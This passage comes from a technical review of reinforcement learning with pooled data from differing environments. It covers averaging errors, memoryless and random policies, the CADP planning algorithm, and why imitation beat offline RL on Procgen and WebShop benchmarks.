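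- Labbi and colleagues assume that each environment follows a common process with probability 1 − ε_p and its own process otherwise, which puts it within an L1 distance of 2ε_p from the common one. Their limit on the loss per episode includes a term of order H(Hε_p + ε_r), where ε_r is the largest difference in rewards. They compare policies through the common process, which need not be the average of the environments, so the first-order errors don't cancel in their analysis.
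- Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, use the largest difference in the probability of any single next state. This can be tiny when the environments have nothing in common. If one environment spreads its transitions evenly over 500 states and another over 500 different ones, the measure is 0.001 but the L1 distance from the average is 1.

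Wang, Yang and Su prove that the agents' error, measured as the distance to the average MDP's optimal action values, falls to zero as training continues. The policy can still be poor in the real environments when this error is zero. In their analysis, heterogeneity affects only how fast the error falls. If agents make several updates between averaging rounds, adding more updates eventually makes the error shrink more slowly.

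### What the experiments measured

Jin, Peng and colleagues ran experiments with noisy copies of one common process, using five random MDPs and γ = 0.9. The table gives QAvg's score at each share of noise, which they also call κ.

| Share of noise | QAvg's score | Loss compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.42 | – |
| 0.2 | 35.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 34.14 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 33.29 | 2.13 |

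Each score is an average over 16,000 random seeds, with a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06. Even with 80% noise, the loss is only 6%. On a gridworld with a windy cliff, QAvg's score fell less, from 133.97 to 133.65.

The results fit the prediction that more heterogeneity means a larger loss, but they don't test the limits above. The share of noise is not κ₁ or ε, and the scores can't be based on rewards between 0 and 1, because no policy could then score more than 10. The scores come from the common process without the noise, so they measure neither the averaged gap nor the component gap in any of the five environments. The limit that applies is the one on the component gap, with ε as the distance between the common process and the average MDP. At γ = 0.9, this limit exceeds the largest possible loss once ε is above 0.11, and ε is very probably above that when the share of noise is 80%.

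One likely reason the loss is small is that the noise is unsystematic. If the averaged noise led to the same mix of next states whatever the agent did, it would add the same constant to every action's value. The average MDP's optimal policy would then be the best policy for the common process with a lower discount factor, γ(1 − κ). At κ = 0.8 that is 0.18, so the policy would give little weight to rewards more than one step ahead. Such a policy may still do well on random MDPs, where no action needs a long plan to be worthwhile. This reasoning doesn't apply to environments that differ systematically, like those in the three-action example.

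The loss more than triples each time the noise share doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The loss at 0.2 is 0.19, less than three standard errors from zero, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The loss still plausibly grows faster than the noise share, because a small error in the model changes the choice only between actions that are nearly equally good.

Labbi and colleagues also report losses in the common process instead of the agents' own environments, to simplify the computation. On a small gridworld and a synthetic problem, these losses grew only slightly with heterogeneity and fell as more agents took part. Those experiments, too, give little evidence of how much each agent loses in its own environment.

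### When the gap is zero

When the logs have no skewed weights, the second-order formula shows that the mismatch requires two differences between environments. An early difference must make some environments more likely than others in a state, and a later difference must make the environment matter there. If either is missing, the average MDP values every Markov policy correctly, and its optimal policy has no averaged gap. With context-blind logging and good coverage, this happens in several cases.

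- If there is only one decision, as in the ARDS fluid trial, nothing beforehand could separate the environments.
- If the environments differ only in their rewards, every policy reaches the same states equally often in all of them. The two coins from earlier are of this kind.
- If the environments differ at only one step of the episode, any separation comes too late to matter.

The gap also vanishes if the state identifies the environment. Suppose the hospitals share a starting state, but every later state includes a measurement that only one hospital takes. Each later state then appears in only one hospital's data, so its data weight there is 1 and the average MDP contains that hospital's true transitions. The average MDP therefore consists of the separate hospital MDPs joined at the starting state. Logging has to be context-blind only in the starting state, because every later state identifies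 the hospital.

None of these conditions guarantees a small component gap. In the ARDS trial, conservative fluids have no averaged gap, but their component gap in the highly inflamed group is 10 percentage points.

Averaging can cause a loss even when all environments agree on the best action. In the two-route example, route B is better by 0.04 in both environments. If route A also gives a bonus of 0.01 at the start in both environments, B is still better by 0.03. But in the average MDP, A is worth 0.51 and B is worth 0.50, so the optimal policy takes A and loses 0.03 in both environments. A context-blind log that contains both routes equally often leads to the same mistake, because both environments then reach the left and right states equally often and the data weights equal p(c). As the bonus shrinks, the loss approaches 0.04, exactly twice the largest mismatch. This kind of loss is small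 when the environments differ only slightly, and it is large in the safe, go and detour example.

The average MDP ranks the policy with the highest averaged value first if that policy's averaged value exceeds every other deterministic policy's by more than twice the largest mismatch between a policy's averaged value and its value in the average MDP. This holds even if the environments disagree about the best action.

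### When separate learning overtakes pooling

A learner that knows which environment each trajectory came from could train a separate policy for each. Pooling n environments gives n times as many trajectories, which reduces statistical error, but no amount of data removes the error from averaging. Pooling is therefore better only until there is enough data for the averaging error to outweigh the reduction in statistical error.

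Labbi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of where the balance tips. For a single agent, the best achievable loss per episode after N episodes is about √(H³SA/N), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With n agents that learn together it is about √(H³SA/(nN)), plus the heterogeneity term. Their agents explore while they learn, so for logs the rates are only a guide, and they require good coverage. Using εH(H − 1)/2 for the heterogeneity term, the two losses are equal at

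N = 4HSA (1 − 1/√n)² / ((H − 1)²ε²)

trajectories per environment. For five environments with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.02, that is about 15,000.

| Trajectories per environment | Separate learning: loss up to | Pooled learning: loss up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 15,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If ε is 0.1 instead, separate learning overtakes pooling at about 600 trajectories, because the crossover is inversely proportional to the square of ε. These figures come from comparing worst-case limits, so the actual crossover may be earlier or later. Labbi and colleagues warn that cooperation can become counterproductive if the agents' environments differ too much.

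Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern for SARSA, a method in which agents learn from the policy they are currently following. After n agents take T steps each, the squared error in the parameters is about 1/(nT) plus a constant due to heterogeneity, compared with 1/T for an agent training alone. They suggest starting from the shared solution and then training each agent on its own data. This keeps the fast early progress and avoids the lasting error, but each agent must know which data is its own.

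Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, consider a learner that can interact with a target environment and also has logs from another environment that may differ. Their algorithm keeps one estimate from the target's data alone and one from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. When the logs have good coverage, they give a real improvement only if there are enough of them and the difference between the environments is below a threshold that depends on how long the learner will interact with the target. With poorer coverage, the threshold shrinks in proportion. When the logs don't help, the algorithm does about as well as one that ignores them, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that little improvement on this is possible when coverage is good. The algorithm needs to know an upper bound on the difference in advance.

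If the goal is one policy with a high averaged value, the lasting error from pooling is at most about 0.05 instead of 0.9, with prior weights and ε = 0.02. The labels could instead be used to estimate a policy's value separately in each environment and average the results. Wang and colleagues' limit for this approach has a statistical term that shrinks with the number of trajectories per environment but not with the number of environments. At the rates in the table above, this approach would overtake pooling only at about 5 million trajectories per environment, or about 235,000 if the weights are skewed to 60% and 40%. These thresholds are probably too high, because estimation errors in different environments are independent and partly cancel when averaged.

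## What one policy must give up when environments need different actions

In the safe, go and detour example, one action was best in both environments, so planning with a correct model would have removed the whole loss. In the ARDS fluid trial, the model was already correct, and the loss came from using one policy for two groups that need different treatments. When environments differ in their transitions and also need different actions, a learner can have both losses, and a better model removes only the first.

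### Two doors

An agent faces two closed doors. In environment 1 only the left door opens, and in environment 2 only the right one does. The environments are equally likely. Opening a door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A wrong try changes nothing, and the agent can try any number of times. With a discount factor of 0.9, a success on the second try is worth 0.9, on the third 0.81, and so on.

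In the average MDP, either door opens half the time on every try. The value V of any policy therefore satisfies

V = ½ + ½ × 0.9 V,

which gives V = 0.5/0.55 = 0.909. The real values are quite different.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Averaged value J | Value in the average MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| Pick a door at random on every try | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
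| Try the left door, then the right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.909 |

An agent that knew the environment would earn 1. Without that knowledge, no policy does better on average than trying one door and then the other, because the first try succeeds half the time and the second always succeeds if the first fails. This policy falls short of 1 by 0.05 on average. That shortfall is the value of knowing the environment, and no improvement in the model would recover it. Always trying the left door falls short by 0.5 on average, which is the same 0.05 plus an averaged gap of 0.45.

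All three policies are optimal in the average MDP, where a failed try doesn't change the odds of the next one. In the real environments, a failed try means the other door opens. A tiny imbalance between the environments' probabilities breaks the tie in favor of the worst of the three policies. If environment 1 has a probability of 0.51 and the loggers choose doors at random, always trying the left door has the highest value in the average MDP, 0.912. Averaged over the real environments, its value is 0.51, compared with 0.951 for trying left and then right.

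Data from competent loggers can also mislead a learner. Suppose the loggers always try the left door first and, if it fails, the right door. Of 1,000 first tries at the left door, 500 succeed. The other 500 are followed by a try at the right door, which always succeeds. A method that ignores the step number, as methods for discounted problems usually do, estimates that the right door always opens. It therefore always tries the right door and earns 0.5 on average, while the loggers earned 0.95. A method that estimates separate transitions for each step and avoids actions missing from the log would learn to copy the loggers.

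### When the best policy has to be random

Always trying the same door does badly because a wrong choice stays wrong forever. If the agent instead tries the left door with probability q every time, its averaged value is

J(q) = ½ [ q / (0.1 + 0.9q) + (1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q) ].

At q = 1 this is 0.5. Trying the other door one time in ten raises it to 0.76, and it reaches its maximum of 0.909 at q = ½. The best stationary policy, meaning one that ignores both the step number and the past, therefore chooses at random. Random choice is never necessary in a single discounted MDP.

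Labbi and colleagues prove their result about random policies with essentially the two-door example, except that success earns 10 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the same action gives an average return of 45, while choosing at random gives at least 54. They also ran experiments in which two kinds of environment required opposite actions to reach a rewarding state. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly to raise the averaged value, learned better policies than federated Q-learning, which moves toward the average MDP's optimum. Because they built these environments to contain the conflict, the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

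Their theorem also states that the best stationary policy can do worse than a "history-dependent" one. In the example, two agents pass through the same state, one a step later than the other, and need different actions there. The better policy takes one action at the earlier step and the other action afterwards, and averages 9.36, while no stationary policy exceeds 9.0. But this policy uses only the step number, so it is a Markov policy. The example therefore shows the benefit of knowing the step number, which a policy without memory can be given.

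A policy doesn't need randomness if the number of steps is fixed and its actions can depend on the current step. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that any random Markov policy can be converted into a deterministic, step-dependent one whose averaged value is at least as high. If the policy is fixed at every step but one, the averaged value is a linear function of the action probabilities at the remaining step, so it is highest when a single action has all the probability. Making this change one step at a time removes all the randomness without lowering the averaged value.

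### Guessing until correct

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) find the same problem in a learner that trains on a limited number of situations and then faces new ones, such as unfamiliar images or game levels. Several decision processes are consistent with its training data, and it doesn't know which one it is in. They model this by drawing one of those processes at the start of each episode and keeping it fixed, which is the structure of a hidden environment. Their environments are the learner's guesses about the world, while those in pooled logs are real patients or sites.

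Their first experiment was a many-door problem. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent then guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained a standard deep Q-network on 10,000 images. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

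For a policy that can't remember its earlier guesses, they derive the best probabilities. If the policy chooses label y with probability π(y), and y is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is 1/π(y) − 1. Let p(y) be the probability that y is correct. Without discounting or a limit on guesses, the policy should minimise Σ_y p(y)/π(y), which gives

π(y) ∝ √p(y).

Suppose one label has a 90% chance of being correct and another has a 10% chance. A policy that always guesses the likelier label has a 10% chance of never finishing. Guessing the labels in proportion to their chances, 90% and 10% of the time, averages one wrong guess. The square-root rule guesses them 75% and 25% of the time and averages 0.6 wrong guesses, the fewest possible for a memoryless policy. That is six times the average for an agent that remembers its first guess, which can try the likelier label first and switch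 if it is wrong, averaging 0.1 wrong guesses.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not always help. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a maze shaped like a binary tree, in which the agent goes left or right at each of n levels. The goal is at the far left in one environment and at the far right in the other, and reaching any other leaf returns the agent to the top. The best stationary policy chooses at random at the top and then keeps going in the same direction. With ten levels and a discount factor of 0.99, its value averaged over the two environments is 0.83. The average is 0.45 for a policy that always goes left and only 0.009 for one that chooses at random at every level, because the latter reaches the goal on average once in 1,024 passes.

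They also propose a practical algorithm, LEEP, which trains several policies on different random samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps the policies close to a combined policy, which favours any action that at least one of them gives a high probability. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP clearly outperformed a standard policy gradient method on new levels in three video games and matched it in a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. LEEP requires control over which levels each policy trains on, which isn't possible with an unlabelled pooled log.

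### The best policy is not a vote

Solving each environment separately and then combining the solutions, for example by taking the action that is best in most environments, does not work as a general method. Ghosh and colleagues show this with two small examples.

- Action "switch" earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and costs 200 in the rest, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal with probability 0.99, but it loses 1.01 per step on average. Choosing at random between the two loses half as much.
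- Two environments are equally likely. "Switch 1" earns 1 in the first and costs 2 in the second, and "switch 2" does the opposite. The best single memoryless policy always stays, although staying is optimal in neither environment.

The average MDP gives the right answer in both examples because the environments differ only in their rewards. Solving the environments separately avoids errors from averaging transitions, but combining the resulting policies introduces another error.

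### The starting state matters

Theorem 1 of Jin, Peng and colleagues shows that the best single policy can also depend on where episodes begin. Their example has two states, which we can call "rich" and "poor". In the poor state, the agent can wait without penalty or take an action with a small penalty. That action moves it to the rich state in environment 2 but has no benefit in environment 1.

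If episodes start in the rich state, the agent can reach the poor state only in environment 1, so it should never pay in the poor state. If episodes start in the poor state, the agent could be in either environment, and the large reward in environment 2 more than makes up for the wasted cost in environment 1, so it should pay at least some of the time.

The researchers also prove that the conclusion holds when a small enough "leak" probability connects the states in both environments. A hospital policy that is best for newly admitted patients may therefore not be best for patients with the same recorded condition who transfer from another ward, because the two groups contain different mixes of patient types.

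### Why an exact solution is hard

Finding the best single policy is NP-hard, a result Su and Petrik credit to Steimle, Kaufman and Denton and to a 2019 paper by Peter Buchholz and Dimitri Scheftelowitsch. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* proves that the problem is hard even with only three steps, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction 7/8 + ε of the best averaged value for any ε > 0.

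The figure 7/8 comes from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every one of many clauses holds. Each clause names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause requires. To see the connection in the simplest case, where policies ignore the step number, let each clause be an environment that presents its three variables one after another as states. The policy's action assigns the variable a value, and the reward is 1 if the clause holds. The policy doesn't observe which clause it is in, so it must give a variable the same value in all of them. Its average return across environments is then the share of clauses that hold. Assigning values at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since only one of the eight combinations makes a given clause fail, and it is NP-hard to guarantee a better share.

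The difficulty comes from differences in transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a survey, explains this using Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can beat in one environment without doing worse in another. If the environments share their transitions, every such policy maximises a weighted average of the values for some choice of weights, and solving one MDP with rewards averaged using given weights finds the best policy for them. If the transitions differ, maximising a weighted average still leads to a Pareto-optimal policy, but doing so is NP-hard. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) study a harder version in which the agent also observes the current state only partly.

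### Three approximate algorithms

Planners therefore mostly use approximations. Su and Petrik describe three that work backward from the last step, as ordinary backward induction does. They differ in what they average.

**The mean value problem** is to solve the prior-weighted average MDP, so this method makes all the errors of joining steps from different environments.

**Weight-Select-Update (WSU)** keeps a separate value function for each environment. At step h it computes the value Q_{c,h}(s, a) of each action in each environment, given the actions it has already chosen for later steps. It selects

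π_h(s) = the action a that maximises Σ_c p(c) Q_{c,h}(s, a),

and then updates each environment's value for that action. Every continuation stays in its own environment, so the method doesn't join steps from different ones. But it uses the same weights p(c) in every state, although reaching a state can make some environments likelier than others.

**Coordinate ascent dynamic programming (CADP)**, Su and Petrik's own method, corrects the weights. It starts with any policy and repeats two passes:

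1. A forward pass computes b_{c,h}(s), the probability that the environment is c and the current policy is in state s at step h. At step 1 this is p(c) in the starting state. After that, b_{c,h+1}(s′) = Σ_s P_{c,h}(s′ | s, π_h(s)) b_{c,h}(s).
2. A backward pass is the same as WSU except that it uses b_{c,h}(s) in place of p(c).

The method stops when the averaged value no longer rises. No update lowers this value, because the weights at step h depend only on earlier actions, which the backward pass has not yet changed, and the values depend only on later actions, which it has already updated. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the method must stop, but in the worst case it may go through exponentially many of them first.

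Like the data weights in a pooled log, these weights reflect how likely each environment is in a given state. The data weights depend on the loggers' behaviour, while CADP recalculates its weights for each new policy.

A change to the safe, go and detour example distinguishes the three methods. State X now has two actions, "collect" and "leave". Collecting gives a reward of 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, while leaving gives 0.45 in both. Going leads to X only in environment 1, so the best plan is to go and then leave, which gives a reward of 0.45 half the time.

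| Method | First action | Action at X | Averaged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value problem | Go | Collect | 0 |
| WSU | Safe | Collect | 0.2 |
| CADP, starting from the mean value policy | Go | Leave | 0.225 |
| CADP, starting from the WSU policy | Safe | Collect | 0.2 |

Collecting is worth 0.5 on average and leaving 0.45, so both the mean value problem and WSU choose to collect. WSU then correctly computes that going to X and collecting earns nothing, so it plays safe. CADP does better if its starting policy goes to X, because its weights then reflect that only environment 1 gets there. If it starts from the safe policy, no episode reaches X, so all the weights there are zero and give no basis for changing the action. To improve, CADP would have to change its actions in both states at once. Su and Petrik acknowledge this limitation, which is why CADP guarantees only a local maximum.

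### How much the average model cost in benchmarks

Su and Petrik compared the methods on five simulated problems. For each problem, they drew many possible models from a probability distribution inferred from limited data, computed policies on some of the models and tested them on others. The table gives the average returns over 50 steps, or 15 for HIV, where higher is better. The last row is for a planner that always knows the true model.

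| Method | River swim | Pest control | Pest control, fewer models | Inventory | HIV treatment (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value problem | 201 | −704 | −2,147 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | 203 | −542 | −1,915 | 323 | 42 |
| CADP | 204 | −361 | −1,067 | 323 | 42 |
| Known model | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

The difference between the mean value problem and CADP is roughly the loss from planning in the average MDP, and the difference between CADP and the last row is roughly the loss from not knowing the environment. The first estimate may be too low and the second too high, because CADP may miss the best Markov policy. In the inventory and HIV problems, averaging the models caused no measurable loss, and all of the shortfall came from not knowing the environment. In the two pest-control problems, averaging accounted for 64% and 85% of the shortfall.

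The gain in the smaller pest-control problem is the largest but also the least certain, because that test used only 100 models and returns varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 1,986 for CADP and 3,577 for the mean value policy. CADP reached essentially the same return from three different starting policies in that problem, including a random one, so the trap in the modified example did not appear. CADP took 2.5 to 27 times as long as solving the mean value problem, but never more than 70 minutes.

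All the models in a benchmark are versions of one problem with different parameters, so these results are better evidence about uncertain estimates than about hospitals or robots that really differ. WSU and CADP also need the transitions and rewards of each environment separately. The mean value problem needs only the average transitions and rewards, but even these can't always be obtained from a pooled log.

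### What a policy without memory gives up

Even the best Markov policy can be far from the best history-dependent policy. Su and Petrik prove that in some problems this gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. This happens, for example, in a problem with one state, two actions and two equally likely environments, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step for a different action. Any Markov policy averages ½ per step, or 50 over 100 steps. A history-dependent policy can identify the right action from the first reward and average 99.5 over the same 100 steps.

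The average MDP gives the correct value for every Markov policy here, so the whole shortfall of 49.5 comes from the lack of memory. Labbi and colleagues prove that history doesn't help when environments differ only in their rewards. Their result is consistent with the example because their histories contain only states and actions, whereas the agent in the example learns from its rewards.

In Su and Petrik's benchmarks, methods that use history mostly did worse than CADP. Two solvers for partially observable problems failed to produce a policy within 900 minutes in three of the five problems, and scored below CADP in the two they finished. Another method was based on Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible environment and acts as if it were the real one. It scored 327 in the inventory problem against CADP's 323, but did far worse in the other four. Thompson sampling has guarantees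 only for long horizons, and episodes of 15 to 50 steps may be too short for it to make up the reward it loses while finding out which environment it is in.

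## Offline reinforcement learning against imitation on pooled benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also apply their theory to neural networks. They argue that the average MDP explains a result from *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024), in which imitation, which trains a network to predict the logger's action, beat offline reinforcement learning on data from many environments. Most details of that result fit other explanations at least as well.

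### Sixteen games and a web shop

Mediratta and colleagues used two simulated settings, Procgen and WebShop. Procgen consists of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among up to 15 actions. All levels of a game have the same reward function but differ in layout, appearance and starting state. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than a million products, where the agent has to find and buy the item described in a written instruction. Each level or instruction is an environment. The training data covered 200 levels per game and 398 instructions, and they tested the policies on 100 other levels and 500 other instructions.

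For each game, the "expert" log holds a million steps of play by an agent trained online with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. A second, mixed log comes half from this agent and half from an earlier version of it that scored half as well.

They compared behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, with three offline RL methods. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that are likely in the log, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for unlogged actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating them. They also tested two transformer models that take the recent history of the episode as input. Both imitate the logged actions, but one, the Decision Transformer, also takes a target return as input.

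On the expert log, imitation had the best overall score on both training and unseen levels. The table gives average returns in seven of the games, with training levels before the slash and unseen levels after it.

| Game | Imitation | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 2.2 | 8.5 / 1.7 |
| Climber | 8.3 / 4.9 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 5.2 / 2.3 |
| Heist | 7.8 / 2.4 | 3.7 / 0.4 | 5.0 / 0.6 |
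| Maze | 9.0 / 4.5 | 7.3 / 3.0 | 7.5 / 2.7 |
| Fruitbot | 27.4 / 21.2 | 19.4 / 17.0 | 27.5 / 25.2 |
| Bossfight | 7.2 / 5.9 | 8.6 / 8.1 | 8.5 / 7.6 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 / 17.7 | 26.4 / 22.4 | 24.1 / 22.9 |

Imitation scored higher than all three offline RL methods in 12 of the 16 games, both on training levels and on unseen ones. It did so again with the mixed log, in 12 games on each set of levels, although offline RL usually outperforms imitation on mediocre data from a single environment. In WebShop, imitation of human shoppers also beat BCQ and CQL on unseen instructions.

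To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues repeated the Procgen test with data from a single level. With mixed data, offline RL matched or beat imitation in most games. The ranking therefore changed when the data came from many levels, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

### Can the levels be averaged at all?

Averaging can mislead a learner when the loggers act on knowledge of the environment. That can't have happened in the expert logs, because one PPO agent played all 200 levels of a game and chose its actions from the current image, so in a given state it behaved the same way whatever the level. In Wang and colleagues' example, by contrast, each of the two contexts has its own near-expert logger.

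The other source of error, joining steps from different levels, requires the same state to occur in several levels. Here the state is an image that shows background colours, layout and objects, and there are only 200 levels, so many images reveal which level they come from. For those images averaging does no harm, as with the hospitals that each take their own measurement. Some images may still be ambiguous, and a network may fail to distinguish levels that look alike. But that failure is a fitting error, which a larger network or longer training could reduce. Longer training does not remove the error from averaging, because it only fits the average MDP more closely.

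In WebShop, the agent reads the instruction, which is what distinguishes one environment from another. Nothing is hidden, yet imitation still won.

The transformer results also suggest that the level isn't hidden from the policy. If one image didn't reveal the level, a model that remembers earlier images should have an advantage. But the transformer trained by imitation scored lower than plain imitation on unseen levels in all 16 games, and higher on training levels in only four. This is weak evidence, because the two networks differ in more than memory.

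Mediratta and colleagues also raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the dataset at a million steps. This clearly improved scores on unseen levels and barely changed scores on training levels. Using ten times as much data from the same 200 levels raised both scores only slightly. The second result is consistent with averaging error, which doesn't shrink with more data, but ordinary overfitting to 200 levels predicts both results.

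The single-level test is the best evidence that averaging hurts offline reinforcement learning, because one level leaves nothing to average. But the test also gave the learner 100,000 trajectories from that level, while the pooled log held only about 5,000 steps per level. A tenfold larger log gave only a small gain, which suggests that the amount of data does not explain the whole difference. Fitting values for 200 levels at once is also harder for a network than fitting them for one.

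### Pessimism, coverage and network size

Mediratta and colleagues believe that offline RL avoids actions it hasn't seen and so chooses poor ones in unfamiliar levels, while imitation copies the action from the most similar training state. This could explain why offline RL does worse on unseen levels, but it trailed imitation in just as many games on the training levels, which are more familiar.

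Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, challenge the idea that strong pessimism is what hurts generalization. In their test, a two-joint robot arm has its shoulder somewhere on a circle and has to bring its hand to the centre. The task is the same after any rotation. They trained networks on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, using action values they had deliberately lowered, then tested them at all positions.

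| Largest reduction in value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at new positions, same reduction at all four positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Score at new positions, reduction differs between positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The largest reduction is about ten times the best possible return, which is about 1, yet it did no harm when it respected the symmetry of the task. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, if the reductions are symmetric and leave a large enough margin between the best action and the others, the policy is optimal at new positions with high probability, however large the reductions are. They also prove that a policy can generalize much worse with a mild, uneven reduction than with a severe, even one.

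In a real log, the reductions follow the data coverage, which is rarely symmetric. IQL trained on expert data from one shoulder position scored 0.49 at new positions. Adding a penalty for responding differently to rotated copies of the same image raised the score to 0.98. On poor-quality data, the penalty raised it from 0.32 to 0.85. The shoulder position is part of the state, so the whole problem is one MDP and there are no separate environments to average over. Offline RL can therefore generalize badly without any hidden environment, although this remedy requires knowing the symmetry in advance.

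*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) found that offline RL often falls short because the policy generalizes poorly to states outside the data, not because it is inaccurate on the data. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that scores fall considerably when data from related but different tasks is added to a dataset, and that in a large set of experiments, network scale mattered more than the choice of algorithm. This suggests that averaging over tasks did not cause the drop, since a larger network should have learned a wrong average more accurately, without recovering the lost performance.

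### Drawing an action or taking the likeliest one

Another rival explanation is how the test picks actions. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw an action at random from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari (2026, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*) trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and scored them on unseen levels under both rules, along with an agent that plays at random. The last column shows whether offline RL beat imitation on unseen levels in Mediratta and colleagues' mixed-log experiment. "Yes" means that all three offline RL methods did, and "no" that none did.

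| Game | Random play | PPO, action drawn | PPO, likeliest action | Offline RL beat imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 | No |
| Coinrun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | No |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Dodgeball | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 18.4 | 17.9 | Yes |
| Bigfish | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Bossfight | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 | Yes |

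In Miner, the same network scores five times as much as random play under one rule for choosing actions and half as much under the other. Imitation won in the four games where sampling an action from the policy worked better, and offline RL won in the four where always taking the likeliest action was about as good or better. BCQ and CQL normally take the action with the highest estimated value, whereas imitation policies are often tested by sampling. If they were sampled here, part of imitation's lead may come from the randomness of its choices. This match is only suggestive, because it covers eight games and comes from comparing two separate studies after the fact. Keshari's differences between the rules in Starpilot, Bigfish and Dodgeball are also within the noise.

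A policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation can repeat a failing move forever, like the agent that always tries the same door, while random play eventually gets unstuck. Keshari thinks this likely explains the scores below random play, but he didn't isolate the effect. He also tested another possible explanation. Several Procgen actions have the same effect, so a network can split its preference among them and make a worse action look most likely. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not help, and Miner and Heist stayed below random play.

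In Heist, imitation scored 2.4 on unseen levels and the three offline RL methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while random play scored 3.2 on a similar set of levels. None of the methods had learned anything useful for new Heist levels, so we can learn little about averaging from their ranking there.

### Restoring and hiding the labels

A direct test would give the value network the level number as an extra input during training, so that it no longer averages over levels, and change nothing else. If averaging is why offline RL trails imitation, offline RL should catch up on the training levels. If the cause is poor coverage or overfitting, the level number should make little difference on those levels and could lower scores on unseen ones by helping the network memorize. The policy should not receive the level number, because it would have no such label on a new level.

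The reverse experiment would hide the level, for example by drawing all levels with the same background and showing only the area around the player. Averaging would then hurt offline RL more than imitation. Both experiments need a single rule for choosing actions at test time. Mediratta and colleagues ran neither, but their trajectory file names include the level number, so restoring the labels would be easy.

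### Imitation is only as good as the loggers

Wang and colleagues note that imitation converges to the loggers' policy whatever the MDP. If the loggers are context-blind and choose from the current state alone, copying them earns exactly the average return in the log, with no averaging error. This helps only if the loggers were good. The table compares the averaged values of three policies in four earlier examples, with unlimited data. In the two-door example, environment 1 has a probability of 0.51 and the loggers choose at random. The best Markov policy there uses the step number to try the left door first and the right door second.

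| Example | Copying the pooled actions | Optimum of the average MDP | Best single Markov policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Simpson example | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues' two contexts, η = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safe, go and detour | −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the example that Wang and colleagues use to support their claim, imitation gains almost nothing. In the last row it loses to "go", the average MDP's choice, because the loggers took the low-reward detour a third of the time and a copy does the same. Imitation earns −0.27 in environment 1 and 0.07 in environment 2, while "go" earns 0 in both. If the loggers had chosen "safe" more than five ninths of the time and split the rest equally between the other two actions, copying them would beat "go", but the average MDP would still prefer "go".

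The Procgen logs came from strong players, which gave imitation an advantage. Mediratta and colleagues also trained on samples from the PPO agent's entire learning run, including its early, incompetent play. On this data, all six methods did very badly, even on the training levels.

### Policies for many tasks and mixed dynamics

Averaging is a more likely cause of failure when the state really doesn't identify the environment. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, which found that mixed data produced an "averaged policy", studies agents trained without rewards that can then pursue any reward function. One way to build such an agent is to learn the successor measure, the discounted time that a policy π will spend in a set of states X after taking action a in state s:

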